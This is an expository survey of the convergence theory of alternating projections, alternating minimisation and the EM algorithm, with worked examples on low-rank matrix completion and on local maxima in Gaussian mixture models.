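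N_X(z) ∩ −N_Y(z) = {0},

where N_X(z) is the set of all normals. Two lines that cross in the plane pass this test, while a circle and its tangent fail. The condition also ensures that the meeting is stable. If we push the tangent line slightly away from the circle, the two no longer meet at all, but crossing lines still cross after a small push. Kruger, Luke and Thao (2016), in *About subtransversality of collections of sets*, give an even simpler failure: a line in the plane doesn't meet itself transversally, because shifting one copy sideways leaves no common point.

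In *Transversality and alternating projections for nonconvex sets*, Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis (2016) proved that if two closed sets in a finite-dimensional space meet transversally at a point, alternating projections started close enough to it converge to a point in both sets, and the error shrinks at least geometrically. Earlier proofs had also required one of the sets to be "super-regular", meaning roughly that it looks almost convex up close.

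*Inexact alternating projections on nonconvex sets* (Drusvyatskiy and Lewis, 2018) repeats the short argument that works with that extra requirement. A point z in the first set is projected to x in the second, and x is projected back to z′ in the first. In the triangle z, x, z′, the way the sets meet keeps the angle at x above some α > 0, and super-regularity keeps the angle at z′ from falling much below 90°. By the sine rule, the side from x to z′ is then at most slightly more than cos α times as long as the side from z to x. For two lines, the angle at z′ is exactly 90° and the factor is again cos θ.

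Without super-regularity, the guaranteed rate is weaker. If θ is the smallest angle between a normal of Y and a reversed normal of X, the theorem guarantees any convergence factor per cycle above cos²(θ/2). For two lines at 60°, this bound is 0.75, but the true factor is 0.25.

Transversality is sufficient but not necessary. Two lines that cross in three-dimensional space are not transversal, because some direction is perpendicular to both, yet the iterates stay in the plane containing the lines and converge as before. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues therefore prove their theorem under a weaker condition, intrinsic transversality, which requires that near the meeting point, the direction from a point in one set to a point in the other is never almost normal to both sets. If it were, each point would be almost the nearest in its set to the other, and the projections would make little progress.

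They also show that alternating projections can stall without it. Let X be the nonnegative horizontal axis, and let Y be a row of arches standing on it that shrink towards the origin, each a third the size of the one to its right. The top of each arch and the point directly below it are the closest points of Y and X to each other, so the projections alternate between them. There are arches arbitrarily close to the origin, so the method can start arbitrarily near a shared point and still make no progress.

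This example requires infinitely many arches, which semi-algebraic sets (those described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities) can't have. For two closed semi-algebraic sets, one of them bounded, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove without assuming transversality that if the procedure starts at a point in one set that is close enough to the other, the distance to the intersection goes to zero, but they don't give a rate. The pair (5, 0) and (5, 1) is not a counterexample even if we cut both sets off at some large distance, because that start is not close enough.

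They also prove that almost every shift of one semi-algebraic set relative to another makes every meeting point transversal. This is trivially true when the shifted sets don't meet, and almost every shift of two crossing lines in space separates them, so the result doesn't let us take transversality for granted. *An inexact alternating projection method with application to matrix completion* (2025) also points out that checking transversality in practice requires knowing a point in the intersection, which is what we are looking for.

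Zhu and Li (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Alternating Projection Method for Nonconvex Sets*, drop the assumption that the sets meet. They prove that bounded iterates on semi-algebraic sets converge to a critical point of the distance between the sets if one set satisfies an inequality like Pythagoras's theorem and projection onto the other doesn't stretch small distances too much. The pair (5, 0) and (5, 1) is also a critical point, so the theorem guarantees only that the procedure settles.

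### From projections to alternating minimisation

Alternating projections minimise ‖x − y‖² over x in one set and then over y in the other. Alternating minimisation does the same with any function f(x, y), where x and y may each be a whole block of unknowns. No step raises f, so if f is bounded below, its values converge, but the points (x, y) may not.

A partial optimum is a pair (x*, y*) that neither block can improve alone:

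f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x, and f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x*, y) for every y.

A point that cannot be improved by changing one block at a time need not be a local minimum, because changing both blocks together may lower the objective. For example, f(x, y) = (xy − 1)² has a saddle point at the origin. Its value there is 1, and it stays 1 if we change only x or only y. But moving both to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.98, and moving both to 1 lowers it to 0.

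This f is biconvex: it is convex in x for each fixed y and convex in y for each fixed x. Zhu and Boedecker (2025), in *Disciplined Biconvex Programming*, list k-means and dictionary learning among the problems that can be written in this form. Each step is then an easy convex problem, but the full problem is often NP-hard. For differentiable biconvex problems, the partial optima are exactly the stationary points, and they say that in general alternating methods guarantee nothing better than such a point.

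If f is not smooth, a partial optimum may not be a minimum, even when f is convex. For example, f(x, y) = |x + y| + 2|x − y| has its minimum of 0 at the origin. At (1, 1) its value is 2, and changing x or y alone increases it, but decreasing both equally lowers it to 0 at the origin. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016) describes a function of this kind. The problem comes from a nonsmooth term that involves both variables together. Adding a penalty like |x| + |y| to a smooth convex function doesn't cause it.

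The iterates may also fail to settle. Powell's example has three blocks, each a single number, and the function

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = −(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) + Σᵢ (|xᵢ| − 1)²₊,

where the subscript + means that the term counts only when |xᵢ| exceeds 1. If the other two numbers add up to s, the best value for xᵢ is 1 + s/2 when s is positive and −1 + s/2 when it is negative. Start at (−1.64, 1.32, −1.16) and update the numbers in turn. The first becomes 1.08, the second −1.04 and the third 1.02. In the next round they become −1.01, 1.005 and −1.0025. After two rounds, every sign is what it was at the start and every number is 64 times closer to ±1. The procedure therefore keeps circling close to six corners of a cube, and f approaches 1. None of those corners is stationary, since at each of them f has a slope of 2 in one direction. At the corner (1, 1, 1) the value is −3, and it falls further as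 we continue outwards along the diagonal.

The cycle persists because the procedure always updates a coordinate whose two neighbors nearly cancel. In that direction f is almost flat between −1 and 1, so the update jumps across the cube while barely reducing f. Updating in random order would soon pick the steep direction. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015) notes that small perturbations destroy the cycle, so it is unlikely to occur in practice. Penalizing each update for the distance it moves also breaks the cycle. Still, the example rules out a general convergence theorem for nonconvex functions. Even with two blocks and a smooth convex function, the alternating iterates may never converge to a single point, as a construction in *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) shows.

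### Low-rank matrices

Spurious optima disappear in an important family of nonconvex problems. Suppose the rows of a matrix M are viewers, the columns are films and the entries are ratings, most of them missing. If a few hidden tastes explain the ratings, M has low rank and we can write M = UVᵀ, where each row of U holds one viewer's tastes and each row of V describes one film. Finding the best U with V fixed is a least-squares problem, and so is finding the best V with U fixed.

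The simplest version, with one taste, a symmetric matrix M = zzᵀ and no missing entries, already shows why local search can succeed. We want to minimize

f(u) = ‖uuᵀ − zzᵀ‖² = ‖u‖⁴ − 2(uᵀz)² + ‖z‖⁴.

Setting the gradient to zero gives ‖u‖²u = (uᵀz)z. So u must be a multiple of z, and the only multiples that satisfy the equation are 0, z and −z. The global minima are z and −z. Zero isn't a local minimum, because a small step from it towards z lowers f.

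Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, proved that much the same holds for symmetric positive semidefinite matrices of any fixed low rank when most entries are missing. The observed entries must be a large enough random sample, and M must be "incoherent", which means that no few rows contain most of its weight. Incoherence is needed because a matrix with a single nonzero entry can't be distinguished from the zero matrix unless that entry is observed. The objective also penalises rows of U that are too long. Under these conditions, with high probability, every local minimum reproduces M exactly. Ge, Jin and Zheng extended the result to rectangular matrices in 2017.

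When each measurement is a weighted sum of entries instead of a single entry, the usual condition is a restricted isometry, meaning that the measurements preserve the squared size of every low-rank matrix to within a factor of 1 ± δ. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei showed in 2019 that for rank-one matrices, δ below ½ rules out spurious local minima, which can occur at δ = ½. Their result concerns the shape of the objective. For alternating minimisation itself, *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* cites a proof by Jain, Netrapalli and Sanghavi that it converges to the solution under a restricted isometry, whereas the standard theory guarantees at best a stationary point.

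All of this concerns M, and the factors are another story. For any invertible matrix Q,

(UQ)(VQ⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = UQQ⁻¹Vᵀ = UVᵀ,

where Q⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse. The psychologists' factors were free to rotate, but these can also stretch and shear. As with EM in factor analysis, a transformed starting guess stays transformed: from VQ⁻ᵀ instead of V, the least-squares step returns UQ instead of U. Researchers often add a term that keeps UᵀU equal to VᵀV, and this reduces Q to a rotation, which is also the freedom left in the symmetric case. So the procedure can predict every missing rating correctly while the starting guess decides what counts as a "taste".

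### Expectation–maximisation as a projection

In *Information Geometry and Alternating Minimization Procedures* (1984), Csiszár and Tusnády showed that EM also belongs to this family. The sets now contain probability distributions, and instead of squared distance they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p),

which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, though it isn't symmetric. Suppose for simplicity that the data x and the latent z take finitely many values. The first set contains every joint distribution q(x, z) in which x has its observed frequencies p̂(x). The second contains every joint distribution p_θ(x, z) that the model can produce. The divergence between them splits into two parts:

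D(q‖p_θ) = D(p̂‖P_θ) + Σₓ p̂(x) D(q(z|x)‖p_θ(z|x)),

where P_θ is the model's distribution of the data alone. Projecting onto the first set makes the second part zero, by setting q(z|x) to p_θ(z|x), the current probability of each latent value given the data. Projecting onto the second set refits θ. These are EM's two steps. After the first of them only D(p̂‖P_θ) remains, which is a constant minus the average log-likelihood, so closing the gap between the two sets is the same as maximizing the likelihood.

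Csiszár and Tusnády proved that if both sets are convex and the initial divergence is finite, the divergence converges to the smallest value possible between the sets. Their proof uses two inequalities, the three-point and four-point properties, the first of which is also related to Pythagoras's theorem. Zhu and Li note that researchers have used these properties to prove convergence of the objective's values rather than of the iterates.

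The first set is always convex, because the average of two distributions with the observed frequencies also has those frequencies. The second is convex if, for instance, we know the bell curve of each bird subspecies and only the proportions are unknown. EM then reaches the best likelihood from any start that gives every subspecies a positive share. More than one set of proportions may achieve that likelihood. If two of three subspecies have identical curves, any split of their combined share fits equally well, and EM keeps the ratio it started with.

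When the means are unknown, the second set is no longer convex. For example, averaging the joint distributions for means (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) makes the upper group a mixture of bell curves centered at 1 and 2, which no choice of the model's two means can produce. The theorem doesn't apply, so it doesn't rule out the poor solutions that EM can reach from a bad start.

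## Expectation–maximisation: what each step guarantees, and the two-component case

Even without convexity, no iteration of EM lowers the likelihood. The proof uses little more than the concavity of the logarithm.

### A lower bound that touches the likelihood

Write θ for the parameters, x for the observed data and z for the latent. The log-likelihood L(θ) = log Σ_z p_θ(x, z) is awkward to maximize because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into simpler terms. Jensen's inequality gives a way around this. It states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 9, the logarithm of the average is log 5 = 1.61, while the logarithms average only 1.10. For any distribution q(z) over the latent, we can write the sum as an average under q:

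L(θ) = log Σ_z q(z) · p_θ(x, z)/q(z) ≥ Σ_z q(z) log [p_θ(x, z)/q(z)].

The two sides are equal when the ratio p_θ(x, z)/q(z) is the same for every z, which happens when q(z) = p_θ(z|x). The first step of EM (the E-step) makes this choice at the current parameters θₜ. The right side is then a function B(θ|θₜ) that never exceeds the log-likelihood and touches it at θₜ. The second step (the M-step) moves to the θₜ₊₁ that maximizes B. Therefore

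L(θₜ₊₁) ≥ B(θₜ₊₁|θₜ) ≥ B(θₜ|θₜ) = L(θₜ).

The argument still holds if the M-step doesn't maximize B, as long as it doesn't lower B. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, named the method and proved the inequality for this wider class, which they called generalized EM. Generalized EM is useful when exact maximization takes too much computation, since one sufficiently small gradient step on B is enough.

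The bound also restricts where EM can stop. B and L are smooth curves that touch at θₜ without crossing, so they have the same slope there. If the M-step leaves θₜ unchanged, and θₜ isn't on the edge of the allowed range, B has zero slope at θₜ and so does L. Such a fixed point of EM is therefore a stationary point of the likelihood.

Dempster and colleagues' first example has 197 animals in four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model gives the categories probabilities ½ + p/4, (1 − p)/4, (1 − p)/4 and p/4, with p unknown. The first category can be treated as a pool of two kinds of animal, with probabilities ½ and p/4. The E-step estimates the number of the second kind among the 125 as m = 125p/(2 + p). The M-step treats m as an observed count and sets p = (m + 34)/(m + 34 + 18 + 20). If p starts at 0.5, m is 25 and p becomes 59/97, or 0.608. The next values of p are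 0.624 and 0.6265, and the limit is 0.6268.

In the later rounds, each step leaves about 13% of the previous error. This is also the share of the information about p that pooling destroys. With several parameters, the direction that has lost the largest share of information determines how fast EM converges. So EM is fast when the data nearly determine the latent variables and slow when they leave them uncertain.

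### Whether the estimates settle

As with other alternating procedures, the objective can converge while the parameters don't. Dempster and colleagues claimed that the parameters also converge if every M-step raises B by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance the parameters move, but their argument is flawed. It concludes that late estimates must all lie close together because the squared step lengths have a finite sum. Steps of length 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … have squares that sum to about 1.64, but they cover an infinite distance if they all point the same way.

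Wu (1983), in *On the convergence properties of the EM algorithm*, gave the theory a rigorous basis. Suppose that L has a continuous gradient, that B is continuous in both of its arguments, and that the set of parameters whose likelihood is at least as high as at the starting guess is closed and bounded. Then every limit point of EM (a point that the estimates come arbitrarily close to infinitely often) is a stationary point of the likelihood, and the likelihood converges to its value there. If the likelihood has a single peak and no other stationary point, EM converges to the peak, given a further smoothness condition. Otherwise the limit may be a saddle point or a poor local maximum.

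Vaida (2005), in *Parameter Convergence for EM and MM Algorithms*, works through a small example. The data are twelve draws from a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero, where both coordinates have the same unknown variance and an unknown correlation ρ. Four draws are complete: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other eight lack their second coordinate. The likelihood has two equally high peaks, at ρ = 0.58 and ρ = −0.58, and a saddle at ρ = 0. Each round of EM multiplies ρ by a positive number, so a nonzero guess keeps its sign and leads to the peak with that sign. A guess of zero, which many people would think the most neutral choice, stays at the saddle. A small random push is enough to get away from it, as Dempster and colleagues noted for saddles in general.

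EM can also cycle. If we treat only four of the eight missing coordinates as latent and handle the other four draws directly, the M-step has two equally good answers, which differ in the sign of ρ. A program that always picks the sign opposite to the current one alternates between the two peaks forever and never lowers the likelihood. Vaida proved that, under regularity conditions much like Wu's, the estimates converge if the stationary points are isolated from each other and the M-step has a unique best answer at each one.

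Stationary points are not isolated in factor analysis, where every rotation of a solution is another solution. More recent work helps to explain what can go wrong there. The bound B can also be written as

B(θ|θₜ) = L(θ) − D(p_θₜ(z|x) ‖ p_θ(z|x)),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. So the M-step maximizes the likelihood minus a penalty for changing the probabilities of the latents. A change of parameters that leaves those probabilities alone costs nothing, and the penalty does nothing to stop the estimates drifting that way. Noll (2026), in *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques*, shows that for a class of likelihoods broad enough to cover those met in practice, this argument establishes convergence only for the part of the parameters that the penalty controls. The rest needs extra conditions, and convergence can be slower than geometric.

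### A likelihood with no maximum

Wu's theorem requires a bounded set of parameters at least as good as the start, with none of its edge missing. Gaussian mixtures with unknown spreads don't satisfy this, because their likelihood grows without limit as the first group shrinks onto a single bird. If s is that group's spread, the density at this bird is at least

½ · 1/(s√(2π)),

and every other bird still has at least half of the second group's density, which doesn't depend on s. The log-likelihood is therefore at least −log s plus a constant. Each tenfold reduction in s eventually adds about 2.3 to it. A single bell curve could not do this, because shrinking it onto one bird would make all the others nearly impossible. Here the second curve accounts for them.

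According to *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016), Biernacki and Chrétien showed in 2003 that EM converges extremely fast to such a degenerate solution once it is nearby. As a rough example, suppose the narrow group has a spread of 0.2, the nearest other bird is one unit away, and the wide group's density is about 0.1 at both birds. The narrow group's share of the neighbor is then less than one in ten thousand, so the M-step cuts its spread to about 0.009. After one more round, the spread is too small for an ordinary computer to store.

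*Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* shows that the likelihood is unbounded for every data set. It also shows that, in more than one dimension, a group can cause this by becoming flat in one direction, without shrinking to a point, if its mean lies in the right plane.

With free spreads, then, the highest likelihood is the wrong target, and statisticians look for a good local maximum. But a local maximum can have a very high likelihood and still be spurious. For example, a few birds with nearly equal wing lengths can form a tiny group with a tiny spread that doesn't correspond to any real group. *Inference for Multivariate Normal Mixtures* (2008) counted outright collapses in 10,000 runs of EM for each of several settings. With two groups in two dimensions, collapse became more common as the true means moved further apart, so clear separation doesn't prevent it.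 The paper also studies a penalty on the likelihood that provably keeps EM from degenerating. In one dimension, for instance, we could subtract a small multiple of 1/s² from the log-likelihood for each group, because 1/s² grows much faster than −log s as s shrinks.

### Two equal groups with a known spread

Fixing the spread also removes the infinite likelihoods, because no bird's density can then exceed 1/(σ√(2π)). We now return to the equal mixture of N(μ, σ²) and N(−μ, σ²), with μ > 0 unknown. The population version of EM has a short formula for this mixture.

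Let λ be the current guess for μ. A bird at x belongs to the upper group with probability

w = e^(λx/σ²) / (e^(λx/σ²) + e^(−λx/σ²)),

so the probability of the upper group minus that of the lower is 2w − 1 = tanh(λx/σ²). The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. The M-step averages the wing lengths after multiplying each by this difference, which counts birds from the lower group with their signs reversed. The product tanh(λx/σ²)x is the same for x and −x, so both groups contribute equally and we can average over the upper one alone:

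λ′ = E[tanh(λx/σ²) x], with x drawn from N(μ, σ²).

The formula explains the three fixed points, 0, μ and −μ. Zero is a fixed point because tanh(0) = 0. If the guess is μ, the membership probabilities are correct, so the weighted average of the upper group is its true mean, μ. By symmetry, −μ is also a fixed point.

Daskalakis and colleagues also bounded the error after each step. For any λ > 0,

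|λ′ − μ| ≤ exp(−min(λ, μ)²/2σ²) · |λ − μ|.

The usual way to prove such a bound is to show that an EM update brings two different guesses closer together. That fails here because, for small λ, the update is roughly λ′ = (1 + μ²/σ²)λ. If μ = σ, guesses of 0.01 and 0.02 become about 0.02 and 0.04, so the distance between them doubles.

Their proof keeps the guess fixed and varies the truth instead. Let M(λ, m) be the result of one step from λ when the true mean is m. A correct guess doesn't move, so M(λ, λ) = λ, and the step that EM really takes is

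λ′ − λ = M(λ, μ) − M(λ, λ).

By the mean value theorem, the right side equals (μ − λ) times the slope of M in its second argument, at some m between λ and μ. If this slope is at least c, the step covers at least a fraction c of the distance from λ to the true value μ. M increases with λ, so a guess below μ leads to another below μ, and likewise above, which means the step can't overshoot.

It remains to find c. Differentiating gives

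slope = E[tanh(λx/σ²)] + (λ/σ²) E[tanh′(λx/σ²) x], with x drawn from N(m, σ²).

The second term is not negative, because tanh′ is positive and symmetric about zero, and x is more likely to be near any positive value than near its negative. For the first term, we use 1 − tanh u ≤ e⁻ᵘ. If λ ≤ m, the average of e^(−λx/σ²) is exp((λ² − 2λm)/2σ²), which is at most exp(−λm/2σ²). If λ > m, replacing λ with m only lowers the average of tanh, so the bound for λ = m still holds. Either way, the slope falls short of 1 by at most exp(−min(λ, μ)²/2σ²), which is the factor in the theorem.

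### From an infinite guess and from zero

Take μ = σ = 1. The two bell curves overlap so much that their mixture has a single hump. Start at λ = ∞, which assigns every bird with a positive x to the upper group and every other bird to the lower one. The first step gives the average of |x|, which is

√(2/π) e^(−1/2) + 0.683 = 1.167.

From there λ stays above 1, so each further step multiplies the error by at most e^(−1/2), or 0.607. Nine more steps reduce it from 0.167 to less than 0.002. This bound is quite loose. The derivative of the update is about 0.27 at λ = 1 and smaller for larger λ, so five steps in total are enough. As in the animal example, the derivative is the fraction of information lost by not knowing the labels, so the unlabeled birds give about 27% less information about μ than labeled birds would.

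If EM starts at λ = 0, by contrast, it never moves, so the two components stay identical, and more data would not separate them. A starting guess of 0.001 roughly doubles at each step and passes 0.1 after seven steps. The theorem does not predict this quick escape, because its factor is almost exactly 1 for such small guesses. The escape is slow only when the groups barely differ. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, for example, a small guess grows by 1% per step.

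### Local and global guarantees

Two years earlier, Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, had proved convergence for this mixture from starts near the truth. They compare EM with an idealized "oracle" algorithm that is known to contract towards the best parameters, and show that in a ball around those parameters EM differs from it too little to prevent the contraction. The groups must be sufficiently separated, and the ball grows with their separation. Using the guarantee therefore requires a good first estimate from another method. But their approach is much more general. It also covers regression with missing inputs and mixtures of two regression lines, and it gives error bounds for finite samples.

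Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016), in *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, obtained a global result at the same time as Daskalakis and colleagues, also requiring only that the means be distinct. In several dimensions, where λ and μ are vectors and we can rescale the known covariance to the identity, EM converges to μ if the first guess makes an acute angle with it and to −μ if the angle is obtuse. They also show that when EM must estimate the midpoint between the groups too, it still finds both means, up to a swap of labels, provided the line between the guessed means is not perpendicular to the line between the true means.

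Daskalakis and colleagues state that a perpendicular guess jumps to 0 in a single step, but under their own update formula, such a guess of length 1 shrinks to length 0.61 in one step, and its length is still about 0.07 after a hundred steps. Xu and colleagues correctly state that it converges to 0. The error doesn't affect the main theorem, since the set of perpendicular guesses has zero volume.

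In many dimensions, however, a random guess is nearly perpendicular to μ. The cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√d in d dimensions. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore first run EM from a short random vector, which turns it towards μ in a number of steps proportional to log d. They then lengthen the vector and restart EM from there.

### Finite samples and the assumptions behind the result

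The same researchers show that with n observations, EM's error is of order √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows as the groups move closer together. No method could do much better, because estimating the mean of a single Gaussian already has an error of this order. Their theorem covers a modified EM that estimates the midpoint first, adds the mirror image of every observation, and uses fresh data in each round. Xu and colleagues analyze ordinary EM, which reuses one sample in every round, and prove that its limit approaches the true means as the sample grows, but they do not give a rate.

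Sampling error soon exceeds the error from stopping EM early. With 10,000 birds, μ = σ = 1 and a known midpoint, even the exact maximum-likelihood estimate is typically off by about 0.012. Ten steps of population EM from an infinite starting guess leave an error of about a millionth.

All of these global results assume that the population consists of two different Gaussian groups of equal size, with the same known spread. The equal sizes provide the symmetry that reduced the update to an average over one group. The known spread keeps the likelihood finite, and the Gaussian shape lets EM compute the correct membership probabilities once its estimates are correct. With a third group, even the population version of EM can end at a bad local maximum.

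## Expectation–maximisation with three or more components

In 2006 Nathan Srebro conjectured that, for a population of equally common Gaussian groups with the same known spread, bad local maxima arise only from limited data, so every local maximum of the population likelihood is a global one. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that this is false for three or more groups. They listed the two-group case as open, but Daskalakis and colleagues and Xu and colleagues settled it in Srebro's favor the same year with proofs of global convergence.

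### A maximum that EM cannot leave

Suppose three groups lie on a line, each with spread 1, and their true centers are −R, R and γR. If γ is large, the third group is far from the other two. The best solution puts one fitted center (one of the model's means) on each true center. If the fitted centers are instead at (0, γR, γR), one covers the first two groups and the other two share the third. Moving one of those two near the origin would improve the fit, but it would have to cross a wide gap with almost no data, and the likelihood would fall on the way.

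To prove that there is a maximum near this point, Jin and colleagues compare its likelihood with that on the boundary of the region

μ₁ ≤ γR/3, μ₂ ≥ 2γR/3, μ₃ ≥ 2γR/3.

As γ grows, the average log-likelihood at (0, γR, γR) approaches

−(2R² + 3)/6 + (log 2)/3,

plus a constant that is the same everywhere. The term (log 2)/3 is the benefit of having two centers on the third group, which doubles the density there for a third of the data. On the part of the boundary where μ₂ = 2γR/3, the second center is too far from every group to contribute anything, so this benefit disappears and the limit is at most −(2R² + 3)/6. The same is true where μ₃ = 2γR/3. Where μ₁ = γR/3, no center is near the first two groups, and the value falls without limit. A center that runs off to infinity inside the region doesn't help either.

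So for large enough γ, the point in the middle has a higher likelihood than every point on the boundary, and the likelihood must have a local maximum inside the region. This maximum can't be global, because the best solution has two centers below γR/3 and the region allows only one. More data cannot remove it, since the calculation already assumes an infinite sample. Increasing R can also make it arbitrarily worse than the global maximum. The center at 0 is a distance R from the two groups it covers, which lowers the average log-likelihood by about R²/3, or 33 for R = 10.

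### How often random starts fail

People often start EM by drawing M observations, where M is the number of groups, and using them as the initial centers. Jin and colleagues constructed mixtures for which EM started this way ends at a bad local maximum with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on M.

The true centers form nested clusters. Half lie around −R and half around R, each of these clusters consists of two smaller ones, and so on, with distances shrinking by a factor of 100 at each level. For M = 4 the true centers are −1.01R, −0.99R, 0.99R and 1.01R. If each of the two big clusters gets at least one starting center, no fitted center moves from one to the other, so EM can succeed only if the starting centers split evenly between them. The proof also counts the rare starts with all centers in one big cluster as possible successes.

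The same argument applies again inside each cluster. Suppose every starting point lies reasonably close to the center of the group it came from, and let p(M) be the chance of a start from which EM could succeed. Then

p(M) ≤ 2/2ᴹ + [C(M, M/2)/2ᴹ] · p(M/2)²,

where C(M, M/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the M centers. The first term is the chance that all of them land in one cluster. The bracket is the chance of an even split, after which both halves must succeed. With p(2) = 1, the bound is 0.5 for 4 groups, 0.076 for 8 and 0.0012 for 16. For 32 groups it is about two in ten million. Someone who keeps restarting EM at random would therefore need at least 850 attempts on average with 16 groups, and more than five million with 32.

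Saddle points probably don't explain EM's failures. Jin and colleagues prove that a variant of EM that takes a small gradient step instead of a full M-step has zero probability, from a random start, of converging to a strict saddle (one from which the likelihood curves upwards in some direction). They only conjecture the same for ordinary EM.

These mixtures are a worst case, designed to make random starts fail. In other mixtures, EM can recover even if no starting center is near some group. Suppose the true centers are 0, 10 and 40, and EM starts from −0.5, 0.5 and 40. The center at 0.5 is the closest to the group at 10, so EM assigns it that whole group and half of the group at 0, which moves it to 6.8. The center at −0.5 now accounts for nearly all of the group at 0, and the next round moves the center at 6.8 almost to 10. But if EM starts from 0, 39.5 and 40.5, the first center is the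 only one near the groups at 0 and 10, and it gets stuck between them at 5.

### What the bad solutions have in common

Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, worked out what every local maximum must look like when the groups are equally common and far apart. Each fitted center either lies near the average of several true centers and covers those groups by itself ("one-fit-many"), lies near a single true center, alone or with other fitted centers ("many-fit-one"), or accounts for almost none of the data. For example, if we fit five centers to four groups, one might lie halfway between the first two groups, three on the third and one on the fourth. Two fitted centers can't both stay halfway between two groups, because moving them apart would improve the fit.

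For three evenly spaced groups on a line, Chen and Xi narrow this down to two cases. Either all three centers are right, or one lies midway between two neighboring groups and at least one of the others lies on the remaining group. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) reports much the same behavior for *k*-means.

When groups are well separated, a stuck run of EM is still useful because it usually locates some groups correctly and averages others. Chen and Xi suggest removing the groups it has found and searching again for the rest. But their theorem requires a very wide separation, which in one version grows as the seventh power of the number of groups, and they suspect that more complicated bad solutions appear when groups overlap. The theorem also doesn't give the probability that a random start reaches the correct solution, so we don't know how often ordinary EM fails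 on a typical mixture. In June 2026, *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* still cited the negative results for more than two components as a limit on where EM can be applied.

### Using more components than there are groups

One way to avoid these traps is to give the model more free parameters than it needs. Xu, Hsu and Maleki, in *Benefits of over-parameterization with EM*, studied mixtures whose weights are known and found that EM does better when it estimates the weights anyway. Suppose 70% of birds belong to one subspecies, and the component with weight 0.7 starts on the smaller group. If the weights are fixed and the groups are far apart, the component will stay there. But if EM can adjust the weights, it lowers that component's weight to 0.3 and reaches the correct solution with the labels swapped.

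Chen and Xi expected that with enough extra centers, EM would rarely leave one center to cover several groups. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved this for gradient EM in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, first posted in 2025 and revised in August 2026. Theirs is the first proof that a form of EM recovers general mixtures of more than two groups from random starts.

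The number of components they need comes from the coupon collector's problem. With five equally common groups, the probability that random draws include a member of every group is 4% for five draws, 52% for ten and 83% for fifteen. In general, m equally common groups need on the order of m log m draws. With 16 groups, 92 draws give a 95% chance, which compares well with the hundreds of restarts that the nested example requires.

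Each round of the algorithm first finds near-optimal weights for the current centers, which is a convex problem, and then moves the centers by one small gradient step. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true mixture and the fitted one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the random start, the loss goes to zero, and every fitted center either reaches a true center or ends up with weight zero. The result also holds for finite samples, and the number of samples required grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

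The proof has two stages because the tails of the groups' bell curves overlap. In the first stage, the loss is large enough that we can ignore this overlap. Every true center has a fitted center nearby, and moving each fitted center towards the nearest true one lowers the loss. The gradient therefore can't be small while the loss is large, and after t steps the loss is at most of order 1/t.

The interference remains even at the correct solution, so a bound that ignores it is no longer good enough once the loss is small. In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues show that the resulting errors shrink along with the loss. Some fitted centers lose all their weight on the way, so they track the centers in groups rather than individually, measuring the total weight near each true center, the average position of the fitted centers there, and how widely these centers are scattered. The loss then falls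 to zero at a rate of at least 1/t².

The simulations ran the algorithm 35 times for each combination of m groups and n components. The share of successful runs increased with n, and runs went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at around n = m log m. In one failed run with n = m, a center settled between two true groups, as Chen and Xi's theorem would predict.

The theorem's main weakness is the separation it requires. In d dimensions, the distance between true centers must be at least a large multiple of √(dn), while two observations from the same group are typically only about √(2d) apart. Linking nearby observations would also find groups this distinct, so the theorem is more useful for understanding why extra components help EM than for solving hard clustering problems. Zhou and colleagues believe that a weaker condition would be enough.

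### Why the last phase is slow

When the loss falls as 1/t², each further hundredfold reduction takes ten times as many steps. EM for a correctly specified mixture of two components is much faster, because once it is close to the solution, every step reduces the error by at least a constant factor.

The simplest case that shows the slowdown is a mixture of two equally weighted components, with centers λ and −λ, fitted to data from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct answer is λ = 0. The earlier two-component update becomes λ′ = E[tanh(λx) x], which is about λ − λ³ for small λ. One step shrinks a guess of 0.1 by about 1%, but a guess of 0.01 by only about 0.01%. EM needs about 50 steps to bring λ down to 0.1 and about another 5,000 to reach 0.01.

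When the true distribution is a single Gaussian, there are no bad local maxima, however many components we fit. *Toward Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Paramterized Gaussian Mixture Models* proves that gradient EM converges globally in this case, but guarantees only a rate of 1/√t. In *Learning Overspecified Gaussian Mixtures Exponentially Fast with the EM Algorithm*, however, Assylbekov, Legg and Pak (2025) showed that EM converges geometrically from any start close enough to the solution if the model ties its centers together as the corners of a regular simplex (for three centers, an equilateral triangle) and the weights are suitably unequal. This result doesn't cover equal weights, the most natural choice.

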